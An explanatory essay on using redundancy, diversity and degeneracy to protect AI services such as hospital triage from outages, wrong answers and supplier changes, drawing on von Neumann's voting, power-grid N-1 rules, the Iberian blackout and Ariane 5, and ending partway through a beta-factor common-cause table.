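# Redundancy, diversity and degeneracy as protection against AI failures

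## What redundancy, diversity and degeneracy mean, and how AI services fail

Redundancy, diversity and degeneracy are three ways to arrange a system so that it keeps working when part of it fails. Redundancy means having more components that can do a job than the job needs. Unless otherwise stated, these components are identical, like a second pump of the same model beside the first. Diversity means that the components that can do a job differ in design, origin or behaviour. Degeneracy, a term from biology, means that structurally different components can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others.

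Engineers and biologists developed these ideas for machines and organisms. The ideas now matter for artificial intelligence because many organisations run services on models from a few companies, so a failure at one company can stop work in many places. Some people conclude that these services need backups, but disagree about which kind. Others would rather spend the same money on making a few systems very good.

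### A triage service with one model

A hospital could run its triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, on a single AI model. A voice agent would ask patients about their symptoms by phone or at the desk, the model would assign each a level of urgency, and staff would see them in that order. Some hospitals already use AI for part of this process. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its locations, as Hughes reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (2026). The expansion follows a pilot that cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

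Researchers are more cautious than practitioners about using AI in triage. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies. In four studies of adult emergency patients, the models' pooled score was 0.874 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The score is good, but Ashour and El-Banna concluded that it does not establish that patients do better, and they want trials at several hospitals before anyone uses such tools routinely.

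To protect its triage, the hospital could run a second copy of the same model on another server and switch over when the first copy stops, which is redundancy. It could keep a model from a different company ready, which is diversity. Or it could turn to its ward nurses, who spend most of the day giving drugs and dressing wounds but can also do triage when needed. This is degeneracy, because the nurses have a completely different structure from the model and can do only some of the same things, since the model can't dress wounds and a nurse can't take two hundred calls at once.

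All of these aim at robustness, which means keeping a stated function going under a stated set of disturbances. Whitacre points out in *Degeneracy* (2010), a paper on biological evolution, that "robustness" has no meaning until one says which function and which conditions it refers to. For a medical triage line, a testable claim would be "Every caller gets an urgency level within five minutes, despite the loss of any one server." The same line might still collapse in a flu epidemic if it received three times the usual calls, even with every server running.

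### Sails, oars and twin engines

Degeneracy is easy to confuse with partial redundancy, which means having some spare capacity of the same kind, but too little to make up fully for a failure. Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues (2010), in *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, compare a boat that has twin engines with one that has sails and oars. The engines are copies, and they are partially redundant if the boat needs both for full speed, because losing one leaves it with half its power. If both engines draw on one fuel tank, water in the fuel stops both.

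Sails and oars can both move a boat without fuel, but how well one replaces the other depends on the conditions. Sails are useless in a calm, and oars are impractical for crossing an ocean. So the overlap is partial in a different sense, because it exists only in some conditions, however many oars are on board.

Tieri and colleagues define degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. Whitacre also requires that the elements do different things in other circumstances. Oars meet this requirement if the crew also steers with them or pushes off from the quay. A rival company's model that sits idle until the main one fails would count as degenerate under the first definition, but only as diverse under Whitacre's. Whitacre's definition is more useful here because otherwise "degeneracy" and "diversity" would mean nearly the same thing.

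Degeneracy also applies outside biology. *Networked buffering* (Whitacre and Bender, 2010) gives the examples of a transport fleet whose vehicles can replace one another for only some tasks, and of staff whose job descriptions overlap. The ward nurses are staff of this kind, and they also show a drawback of degeneracy. A degenerate backup is useful in normal times because it has other work to do, but this means it is already busy when it is needed elsewhere, so every nurse who moves to triage leaves a ward short.

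### Three kinds of failure

An AI service can be unavailable or give wrong answers, or its supplier can change or withdraw it. A backup that works well against one of these failures may not help with another.

The most familiar failure is unavailability. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about half an hour, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Some Grok services were down for three and a half hours. Outages are common, though Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

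A second copy of the same model helps here if the fault can't reach it. A copy on another server can take over when one server dies, but if the supplier's routing breaks, a copy behind the same routing is unreachable too. A model from another company would keep the hospital running on most such mornings, though perhaps not that one, while the nurses would keep it running on all of them, but more slowly.

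Wrong answers are harder to deal with because the service appears to be working normally while it gives them. ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people how urgently to seek care, launched in January 2026. The first independent safety evaluation followed in February. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports its main finding, that the service may fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reused the same written cases. In its main analysis, which included 64 clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of them, while other models caught between 94% and 100%.

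A second copy is no use against this kind of failure, since it has the same weaknesses. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient, asking for an urgency level at five points in each conversation. In one variant, they took the majority of five answers from the same model, which amounts to polling five copies, and found no improvement.

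Adding a different model can help because the two models can disagree, which gives the hospital a warning it would not otherwise have. If the hospital had treated a case as an emergency whenever either ChatGPT Health or one of the other models in the comparison did, the pair would have missed at most 6% of emergencies, even if ChatGPT Health had also missed every emergency that the second model missed. The pair would also have made more needless referrals than ChatGPT Health alone, because the other models raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of non-emergencies, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT Health.

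That alarm is useful because a model's own confidence is a poor substitute for it. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots missed 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in all 23 answers. *ELICITED* (2026), another triage test, found that the recent models GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they badly underestimated a patient's urgency, but that a model can also make a large error without reporting lower confidence.

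On this evidence, people look like a strong check, at least when they have time. Three expert clinicians read 50 of the simulated conversations that Srirag and colleagues used. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct urgency levels, each clinician scored at least 0.887, and the best model scored 0.295. The clinicians also tended to wait for more of the conversation before deciding. However, they had no queue of patients waiting, and a ward nurse called away to triage may not be an expert in it.

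An AI service can also fail because its supplier shuts down the model. OpenAI publishes the shutdown dates for its models. On 1 October 2026 it gave notice that the version of GPT-5.1 dated 13 November 2025 would shut down on 1 April 2027. Six months is not long for a hospital that has to test a replacement on its own patients. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further for their own purposes, shut down on the same day as the model they are based on.

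Suppliers give a date when they withdraw a model, but they can also change a model and keep its name. DeepSeek, for example, has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the underlying model several times. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that only two published a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently refers to. None gave outsiders enough information to verify that the model in service is the one described in the safety documents.

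Public weights (the numbers that training produces) also give little protection against changes to a model if somebody else runs it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 access points over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights.

A second copy of a model from the same supplier doesn't protect a hospital against that supplier's decisions, because both copies change or disappear together. A copy of an open-weight model on the hospital's own machines does, because nobody else can alter it or switch it off. Nurses are also a backup that no software company can withdraw. A second company's model helps too, if the hospital has tested it beforehand and keeps testing it, because that company can also change its model without notice.

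### The layers under the service

Several layers have to work for the AI to answer a caller. The top layer is the application, which consists of the hospital's telephone link, its connection to patient records, and the model's triage instructions. Below it is the model, and below that is the vendor that runs the model for customers, with its accounts, safety filters and routing. The vendor depends on a cloud and a network (data centres and the lines that connect them), and at the bottom are chips and electric power.

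Which repair makes sense depends on which layer the fault is in. For example, Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, was good at ranking cases by the likelihood of an emergency. When they instructed it to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been in the application, or at least fixable with an instruction, and a hospital that bought a second model to solve it would have paid for something it could have achieved by rewriting the instructions. They could not confirm this on ChatGPT Health itself, because the version that failed the test is no longer available to the public.

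Reliability engineers would say the layers are in series. A series system fails if any component fails. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a chapter from a textbook for civil engineers, gives the example of a chain, which breaks when one link does. If the components fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of their reliabilities, as Rausand derives in *System Reliability Theory*. If five layers each work 99.9% of the time, the system works 0.999⁵ of the time, or about 99.5%. The hospital would lose its triage service for about 44 hours a year, although each layer is down for less than nine.

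In a parallel system, one component can make up for the failure of another, so the system fails only when all of them fail. TU Delft's example is a ring of dikes with a second ring inside it. Most real systems combine series and parallel arrangements. A hospital that uses models from two companies has its model and vendor layers in parallel. But if both models depend on one telephone link, that link is in series with everything else, and the hospital loses both models if it fails.

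### Independence

How much a parallel backup is worth depends on whether the failures are independent. Two failures are independent if one of them says nothing about whether the other happens. In general, the probability that A and B both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has failed).

Suppose two triage models, A and B, are each unavailable 1% of the time. If they fail independently, B is down for 1% of the time that A is down, so both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If B is down for 10% of the time that A is down, the joint figure is 0.1%, or about nine hours a year. If B always fails when A does, both are down 1% of the time, or more than three and a half days a year, and the second model the hospital paid for adds no reliability.

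The individual models are equally reliable in all three cases, so a hospital cannot tell from either supplier's record alone how often both models will fail together. Engineers have built models of joint failure to estimate this. The joint figure can fall below 0.01% if one component tends to keep working when the other fails, but TU Delft treats that as a case engineers seldom need to calculate.

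Much of the dispute over backups for AI is about where real systems fall between 0.01% and 1%. People who think AI services fail for mostly separate reasons see a second supplier as good value, while those who think the services share causes see little point in paying for one that would fail at the same time as the first. The events of 3 September fit either view. Three services had trouble at the same time, but the companies described different faults, and Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

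The same arithmetic applies to wrong answers, but the triage studies differ on how often models make the same mistakes. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki. When the models predicted who needed a hospital bed, Qwen 3 identified about 79% of the patients physicians had marked for admission, but it also produced many false admissions. The quick-answer version of ChatGPT-5 identified fewer than 25% and leaned heavily towards sending people home. Models that differ so much will often disagree. But the six newer models that Srirag and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than with the correct urgency level at every point in the conversation, so a second model from that group would often have confirmed the first one's mistake.

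## The case for spare copies and spare capacity

Spare copies appeal to engineers because buying another part is often easier than making the part better. *On the Construction of Minimally Redundant Reliable System Designs* (1961), a Bell Labs paper on digital equipment, argues that raising the reliability of every block in a complex system can cost too much, while some redundancy can make the whole system highly reliable even though no single block is.

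The case for spare copies is stronger for a hospital that buys AI, because it can't improve its supplier's model or data centre but can pay for a second copy. An identical copy is also the easiest backup to adopt, since the hospital has already tested the model on its own patients and the same triage instructions work on both copies. A different company's model would need its own tests and probably its own instructions.

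### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematics of redundancy comes from the early days of computing, when machines contained thousands of vacuum tubes that often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956, John von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could give correct answers when every part sometimes gave wrong ones. His simplest method was to build three copies of the machine, give them the same input, and accept the answer that at least two gave.

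Suppose each copy is right with probability R and the copies err independently. All three are right with probability R³. Exactly two are right with probability 3R²(1 − R), since any one of the three can be the one that errs. The majority is therefore right with probability

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

If three independent copies are each right with probability R = 0.9, their majority vote is right with probability 0.972, so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If R = 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352, which is worse than a single copy. Compared with a single copy, voting changes the probability of a right answer by R(1 − R)(2R − 1). This is positive only when R is above one half, because voting makes the copies' more likely result even more likely.

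Some triage tools catch fewer than half of clear emergencies, too few for a majority vote among copies to help. ChatGPT Health caught about 48% in Yamin and colleagues' test. Three copies voting by majority would catch about 47%, even if they erred independently. Copies of one model mostly don't err independently, which is why Srirag and colleagues gained nothing by polling one model five times.

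The formula also assumes that the device counting the votes never fails. Von Neumann dropped this assumption and gave the voter its own probability of error, ε. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the final answer is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If three copies are each wrong 10% of the time and the voter is wrong 1% of the time, the error rate is 3.7%, compared with 2.8% with a perfect voter. A designer can repeatedly triplicate the whole arrangement and vote again, but the error rate settles at about 1.03% because extra copies can't correct the final voter's errors. If the voter is wrong at least one time in six, repeated voting raises the error rate until the output is no better than a coin toss.

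Von Neumann credited discussions in 1951 with the physicists Keith Brueckner and Murray Gell-Mann. According to what appears to be Gell-Mann's recollection, in the Web of Stories archive of recorded interviews, they were trying to prove that a computer could be reliable even if its units worked correctly only slightly more than half the time. Von Neumann's limit of one in six rules that out for voters that take three inputs.

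His result also depends on the copies failing independently. Without that, and without the condition that working copies always agree, the best guarantee he could give for the example above was an error rate of at most 31%. One of his designs replaces every wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same signal. It shuffles the wires between stages to preserve independence, because errors that began in one place would otherwise stay together and could build up.

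Tripling the number of parts at every step of a 160-step calculation would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which von Neumann put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe. Replacing each wire with a bundle of wires took fewer parts, but a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would still have needed about 14,000 wires per bundle to run for eight hours between errors. Adding 25% more wires would have made it about 1,600 times more reliable. Von Neumann called the method impractical for the technology of his day, though not necessarily for nerve cells.

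*Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (Moore and Shannon, 1956) studies a case where redundancy takes far fewer extra components. A relay is a switch that an electric current opens and closes. It can fail by staying open when it should close, or by closing when it should stay open. Putting two relays in a row protects against unwanted closing, since both must close before current flows, but it makes the circuit more likely to stay open when it should close. Putting them side by side has the opposite effect.

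A circuit of four relays can be less likely than a single relay both to stay open when it should close and to close when it shouldn't. The circuit has two pairs in parallel, each made of two relays in series. If each relay independently closes with probability p, current flows with probability 1 − (1 − p²)². Relays that close 90% of the time when they should give a circuit that closes 96.4% of the time. If they also close 10% of the time when they shouldn't, the circuit does so only 2% of the time. Replacing each relay with another group of four, for sixteen in all, reduces failures to close to about 0.5% and wrongful closures to about 0.08%. Moore and Shannon showed that enough relays in the right arrangement can make a circuit highly reliable. The wiring combines the relays' outputs, so there is no separate voter to fail, but the wiring itself has to be sound.

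### Running spares, standby spares and the switch

Voting protects against components that give wrong answers. If a component simply stops, no vote is needed and one working spare is enough. The spare can run alongside the main component all the time, or stand by until a person or an automatic system starts it.

A standby spare lasts longer than one that runs from the start because it isn't running while it waits. If two identical machines each run for 1,000 hours on average and fail at a constant rate, the average time until both have failed is 1,500 hours when they start together and 2,000 hours when the second starts only after the first fails. With rented computing, a standby spare mainly saves money, since a hospital pays for a running copy around the clock.

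A standby spare takes time to start, and it may not work. A failure in a running copy shows up at once in its logs, but a standby can be useless for months before anyone notices, for example because an account has expired or an update has broken its link to patient records. Standby copies therefore need regular drills.

Something also has to detect the failure and switch to the backup. A hospital with two independent models, each down 1% of the time, loses only 53 minutes a year if the switch always works. If the switch works only 95% of the time, the loss grows to about 5.2 hours. The loss is even greater if every call passes through the switch, including when both models are working. A call router that is down 0.1% of the time adds nearly nine hours of downtime a year, ten times as much as the two models behind it.

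The voter and the switch that the hospital added for protection are new single points of failure. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed how imperfect voting circuits affect a redundant computer. The usual remedy is to triplicate the voters too, so that each copy of the next stage has its own. That works inside a machine, but somebody still has to act on one answer at the end. In triage, for example, a nurse who sees both models' results on one screen depends on that screen working.

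Each failure also uses up some of the redundancy. In a voting system of three copies, the first failure leaves two, and both must then work for a correct majority, which makes the pair less reliable than one copy alone. If the copies fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, the trio gives correct majorities for five-sixths as long, on average, as a single copy lasts. It is more reliable than a single copy early on and less reliable later. Spare copies therefore give lasting protection only if someone replaces each failed copy before the next one fails.

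### The N-1 criterion

Power grid operators routinely keep spare capacity to meet the N-1 criterion, their basic rule that a system must keep working after the loss of any single component. The rule is part of EU law under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017). By the definition on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, after a failure the rest of the grid must be "capable of accommodating the new operational situation without violating operational security limits". These limits cover, for example, the voltage at each point and the current in each line.

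Operators begin with a list of contingencies, the losses they want the grid to survive. An ordinary contingency is the loss of one item, such as a line or a generator. The regulation also defines an exceptional contingency, in which several items fail at once from a common cause. So "one" in N-1 means one entry on the list. If an operator lists two lines on the same pylons as a single entry, the grid has to survive losing both.

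The operator then simulates each loss and checks the resulting flows. Suppose three equal lines carry 180 megawatts to a city, 60 on each, and each line can carry 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, so the grid passes the test. At 240 megawatts, each line would carry a safe 80, but losing one would put 120 on each of the others, so the grid would fail. European operators must run this analysis at least once every 15 minutes because demand and generation keep changing.

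After actually losing a line, the operator has to prepare to lose another. The two remaining lines carry 90 megawatts each and the city still has power, but losing one of them would put 180 megawatts on a line that can carry 100. The regulation classes this as an alert state, even though every measurement is within its limits. The operator might start a power station near the city to reduce the combined flow on the two lines to 100 megawatts. According to the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary*, operators must begin such actions to restore compliance "as soon as reasonably practicable".

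The rule covers spare capacity and control rooms too. A grid is also on alert if the operator's reserve falls by more than 20% for over half an hour and the operator can't make up the loss. Operators must have redundant tools for monitoring the grid, operating its switches and talking to other control rooms, so that control rooms don't become the weak point.

### What the test missed in Spain and Portugal

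On 28 April 2025, a rapid rise in voltage set off a cascade of disconnections that cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to carry out the official investigation. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (ENTSO-E, 2026), which summarises the investigation, calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

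Voltage depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it that day, so when one disconnected, the voltage rose, and protective devices at other plants disconnected them too.

The Spanish grid collapsed less than half a minute after its first large loss of generation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, puts that loss, of 355 megawatts in Granada, at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts were lost in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts in five provinces about a second later. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its ordinary power lines to France and Morocco. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), from Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish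 transmission grid, puts the collapse at 12:33:24.

Red Eléctrica says that its grid is "operated to withstand an N-1 contingency, and in some cases even N-2", and that voltages on the transmission network were still within their limits after the loss in Granada. In that narrow sense, the grid withstood its first loss. But N-1 relies on having time to readjust, and the next loss came 19 seconds later. The control room had already chosen a standby spare, a gas-fired plant in the south, to help steady the voltage, but the plant needed an hour and a half to start and was due at 14:00, which was too late.

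Red Eléctrica's report lists the events in order and counts them up to N-12. Its press release, *The SO presents its report* (2025), concludes that the circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The blackout is better described as a few initial problems and a chain reaction than as the extraordinary bad luck the count suggests. Twelve independent failures in one morning would be almost impossible, but these weren't independent. By Red Eléctrica's own account, each disconnection raised the voltage a little and so caused others.

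In its daily simulations, Red Eléctrica also assumed that every plant, including the spares, would meet its obligations. It says that several conventional plants then failed to absorb as much reactive power as the rules required. The expert panel found that voltage support from conventional generators was not effective, but added that the rules didn't specify how quickly they should respond and that plants faced no penalty for missing the target. Many renewable plants did not respond to voltage at all, because they kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output.

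Some of the spare equipment was unused. At 12:32, only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected. Operators had disconnected some of them earlier, when the voltage was too low, and there wasn't enough time to reconnect them by hand.

The grid's last line of defence made the failure on 28 April worse. It was designed for a loss of generation, and it automatically cuts off some customers so that demand falls to match supply. It worked as planned, but cutting demand also raises voltage, and high voltage was the problem.

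*Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the panel's report, notes that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds. That was too short to count as a voltage violation on the official scale for grading incidents, which requires more than 30 seconds. The grid collapsed before the voltage could stay high for that long.

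Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that doubling Spain's power links with its neighbours would not have stopped the blackout, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. N-1 is still a useful rule, because a grid that failed it would be in trouble much more often. But passing it means only that the grid can survive the losses on the list, one at a time, with enough time between them and with spares that respond as the simulation assumes.

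### N-1 for AI providers

The arithmetic of spare capacity in a power grid also applies to the supply of AI, although nobody runs that supply like a grid. Suppose n equal providers share the total demand, and customers can move freely between them. If one fails, the others split its traffic, so the load on each rises by a factor of n/(n − 1). To absorb this, each provider must normally run at no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity.

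Four providers serving 100 units of demand carry 25 each. If one fails, the other three must carry 33.3 each, so each needs room for about 33.4 and should normally run at no more than 75%. Having more providers makes the protection cheaper:

| Equal providers | Highest normal load | Capacity each needs to serve 100 units in total | Extra capacity compared with demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100 | 100% |
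| 3 | 67% | 50 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 33.4 | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 11.2 | 11% |

Real providers differ in size, which increases the spare capacity needed. Together, the smaller providers need enough free capacity to take over the largest one's load. If one provider serves 60 units and three others serve 40 between them, those three need 60 units of free capacity and can normally run at only 40% of their total capacity.

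With too little spare capacity, one provider's failure can bring down the rest. Suppose each of the four equal providers can handle 30 units, for a total of 120 against a demand of 100. When one fails, each of the other three receives 33.3 units, which is 11% over its limit. If one of them crashes from the overload, its customers move to the last two, which then face 50 units each and crash as well. All four have then stopped, even though the three left after the first failure could handle 90 units between them.

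Customers' software can speed this up because programs commonly repeat a request that gets no answer, so a service that is already too busy receives the same request several times. If everyone who uses the failed provider has chosen the same second provider, that provider's load doubles from 25 to 50 units, more than even the 33.4 units of capacity required under N-1. The companies gave other explanations for the outages of 3 September 2026, but any group of providers with too little spare capacity could fail like this.

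Providers can stop the chain of failures by refusing some of the traffic. If each of the three survivors in the example accepts 30 units and immediately turns the rest away, they serve 90% of demand and stay up. A grid operator does something similar when it cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. The hospital would want a contract that puts its triage line among the last to lose service, and it could help by keeping its less urgent uses of AI off the backup.

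Naming a second supplier is therefore only part of an N-1 plan. The hospital also needs to know that the second supplier will have capacity on the day the first one fails, when thousands of other customers want it too. It can buy reserved capacity, or at least test what happens when it moves all its calls at once. A test on a quiet Sunday will show little about the effect of competition from other customers, which no single hospital can simulate.

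### Why a busy service is slow

A service that has to answer quickly needs more spare capacity than it takes to absorb a failed copy's traffic. The simplest model of a queue has one server, customers who arrive at random, and service times that vary randomly around an average S. Let ρ be the utilisation, the share of time that the server is busy, and let T be the average time a customer spends waiting and being served.

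A new arrival finds some number of customers already there, N on average. In this model each of them will take another S on average, including the one at the front, because the time already spent on that customer doesn't reduce the expected time left. The newcomer's own service takes S as well, so T = S + N × S. The average number present equals the arrival rate times T, and the arrival rate times S is ρ, so N × S = ρT. Therefore T = S + ρT, and

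T = S / (1 − ρ).

Raising a server's utilisation from 75% to 95% gets about a quarter more work out of it, but the average customer's time in the system rises fivefold, from 4 service times to 20.

Suppose the triage line works like this and assessing one caller takes a minute on average. At 75% utilisation, callers get an urgency level after four minutes on average. But times vary, so a hospital that promises an urgency level within five minutes would miss that target for about 29% of callers in this model. At 95% utilisation, it would miss it for about 78%. A real AI service handles many requests at once, which keeps waits short until it is quite busy, but waits still rise steeply near full capacity.

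This is a problem for the N-1 table. Four providers running at 75% can just absorb the loss of one, but the other three would then run at almost 100%, where queues keep growing. To keep the survivors at 75% after a failure, each provider would need 44.4 units of capacity for every 100 units of total demand, and would normally run at 56%. Total capacity would then exceed demand by nearly 78%, instead of 33%.

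### When slack was missing

Slack is capacity left unused in normal times for when demand rises or a part fails. Managers looking for savings see it as waste, and on most days they are right. The Iberian blackout is a case where having too little slack did harm.

The slack in question was the ability to control voltage. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, found that one generator became unavailable the night before the blackout and that nobody had replaced it by the next day. The schedule for the day of the blackout had the lowest number of voltage-controlling units recorded in 2025. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that the government's investigation also found too little capacity for voltage control, along with planning failures and plants that disconnected too early.

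A report commissioned by aelėc, the electricity companies' association, blames the blackout on insufficient capacity to absorb reactive power and on Red Eléctrica's management of the grid, according to Strategic Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (2025). The article adds that only 7.5% of the potential capacity was available in Andalusia.

All of these parties except EPRI and the expert panel had something to lose. The association's members own power plants that Red Eléctrica blames, and Red Eléctrica maintains that the units it scheduled would have been enough if they had all done what the rules required. The panel declined to name a single cause. The two sides disagree mostly about who was at fault. Either the grid had too few voltage-controlling units, or it had enough but they controlled voltage less than they were supposed to. In both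 cases, another unit already running would have given the operators more margin, though it might not have prevented the collapse. If spares sometimes deliver less than expected, that is a reason to keep more of them than the calculation requires.

### What slack costs

Those who favour efficiency reasonably reply that a blackout like this is rare and slack costs money every day. Four AI providers that follow the N-1 rule need a third more capacity than their customers use. Customers who pay for the extra chips and data centres have less to spend on other things, which for a hospital could include nurses. Even the European regulation requires operators to choose actions that are "economically efficient" as well as effective.

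The benefit of each further copy also shrinks fast. For a model that is down 1% of the time, an independent second copy saves about 87 hours of service a year. A third would save less than one more hour, cutting the remaining downtime to about 32 seconds a year. If each running copy costs €87,000 a year, the hospital pays about €1,000 for each hour the second copy saves and about €100,000 for each hour the third one saves. The second may be worth buying for emergency triage but not for a tool that summarises meetings. If failures are independent, it's hard to imagine a hospital service for which the third would be worth buying.

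Systems that share spare capacity also need less of it. Suppose two triage lines each have their own queue and one server that is busy 75% of the time. Callers spend an average of 4 service times in the system. If the lines share one queue and the next caller goes to whichever server is free, the average falls to about 2.3 service times without any new equipment. The hospitals could instead save money by keeping the average at 4 and letting both servers be busy about 87% of the time, which cuts the spare capacity they need by almost half.

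Grid operators share reserve capacity. European law distinguishes between exchanging reserves, where one operator has exclusive use of capacity in another's area, and sharing them, where several operators count the same capacity towards their own requirements. Sharing is cheaper because the operators are unlikely to all need the reserve at once.

Hospitals could do the same for AI. Suppose ten hospitals each run an open-weight model on their own server, and each server is down 1% of the time. Each hospital could buy its own spare, or all ten could share one. If the servers fail independently, two or more are down at once only about 0.4% of the time, so one shared spare would almost always be enough. An AI company can make spare capacity cheaper still by using idle chips for work that can wait, such as processing large files overnight, and dropping that work when urgent traffic arrives.

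This is a strong argument for sharing a backup server rather than giving every hospital its own. But a shared spare is enough only if the hospitals need it at different times. If all ten servers run the same software and a faulty update stops them all at once, ten hospitals will try to move onto a server that has room for one.

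## The case for backups that differ from one another

When a faulty update stops ten identical servers, an eleventh with the same software is no protection. This is a common-mode failure, in which several components fail together from one shared cause, and it is the main argument for backups that differ. Spare copies work well against faults that strike one copy at a time, such as a worn-out disk, but a design mistake is present in every copy. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that all copies fail together if they receive the same input and it triggers a design fault. They add that as engineers protect a system better against wear, design faults cause a larger share of its remaining failures.

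### The spare that failed first

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about half a minute after lift-off on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units had identical hardware and software. One supplied steering data while the other ran alongside it as a spare, and the main computer was to switch to the spare if the active unit failed.

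The software in both units converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. When the number grew too large, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The spare shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke apart.

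The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well because horizontal velocity built up five times more slowly. The calculation that failed had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but engineers had kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same. The specification for the units left out Ariane 5's flight path, and engineers never tested the units on a simulation of it.

The shutdown was deliberate. Its designers had random hardware failures in mind, and it makes sense to turn off a physically broken unit and use the spare. Here the design led to what the board called the "switch-off of two still healthy critical units of equipment". A unit that had carried on with its best estimate would have been more useful than a spare with the same fault.

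The Ariane 5 failure is a strong argument against relying on identical copies, but a weaker one for diversity. The board made 14 recommendations, and none was for separately written software in the spare. It wanted engineers to turn off functions that a flight doesn't need, test with realistic flight data, and keep sensors sending the best data they can. A second team would have worked from the same specification, which left out the Ariane 5 flight path and required a shutdown on any error. That team might still have avoided the fault. The original engineers identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected only four, so another team could easily have protected a different four.

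Identical copies don't always share a software failure. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of their software on loosely linked machines. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software failures, because many of them occurred only when a machine was in a particular state, and the two machines were seldom in the same state. The two units on Ariane 5 were measuring the same flight at the same moment, so both failed.

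### The beta-factor model

Engineers need to estimate how often copies fail together. The nuclear industry has studied this problem for decades, and in 1989 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a guide, *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues). The simplest method is the beta-factor model, which is also common in process industries such as chemicals. A literature review co-written by Punnekkat of Mälardalen University calls it the de facto standard because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it.

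In the model, a share β of a component's failures comes from causes that all the copies have in common, and the rest comes from causes particular to one copy. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* lists vibration, temperature, contamination and poor maintenance among the typical common causes. When a common cause occurs, every copy in the model fails, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains.

Suppose each copy is down with probability q. Two copies are then both down with probability of about

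βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term is the common cause, and the second is two separate failures that happen to coincide. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.001 and 0.000081, so both copies are down about 0.00108 of the time. Independence would give 0.0001. Further copies shrink only the second term, so no number of them can bring the total below 0.001:

| Copies | Time with all copies down, if independent | Time with all copies down, if β = 0.1 |
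|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6 hours a year | 87.6 hours a year |
| 2 | 53 minutes a year | 9.5 hours a year |
| 3 | 32 seconds a year | 8.8 hours a year |
| 4 | 0.3 seconds a year | 8.8 hours a year |

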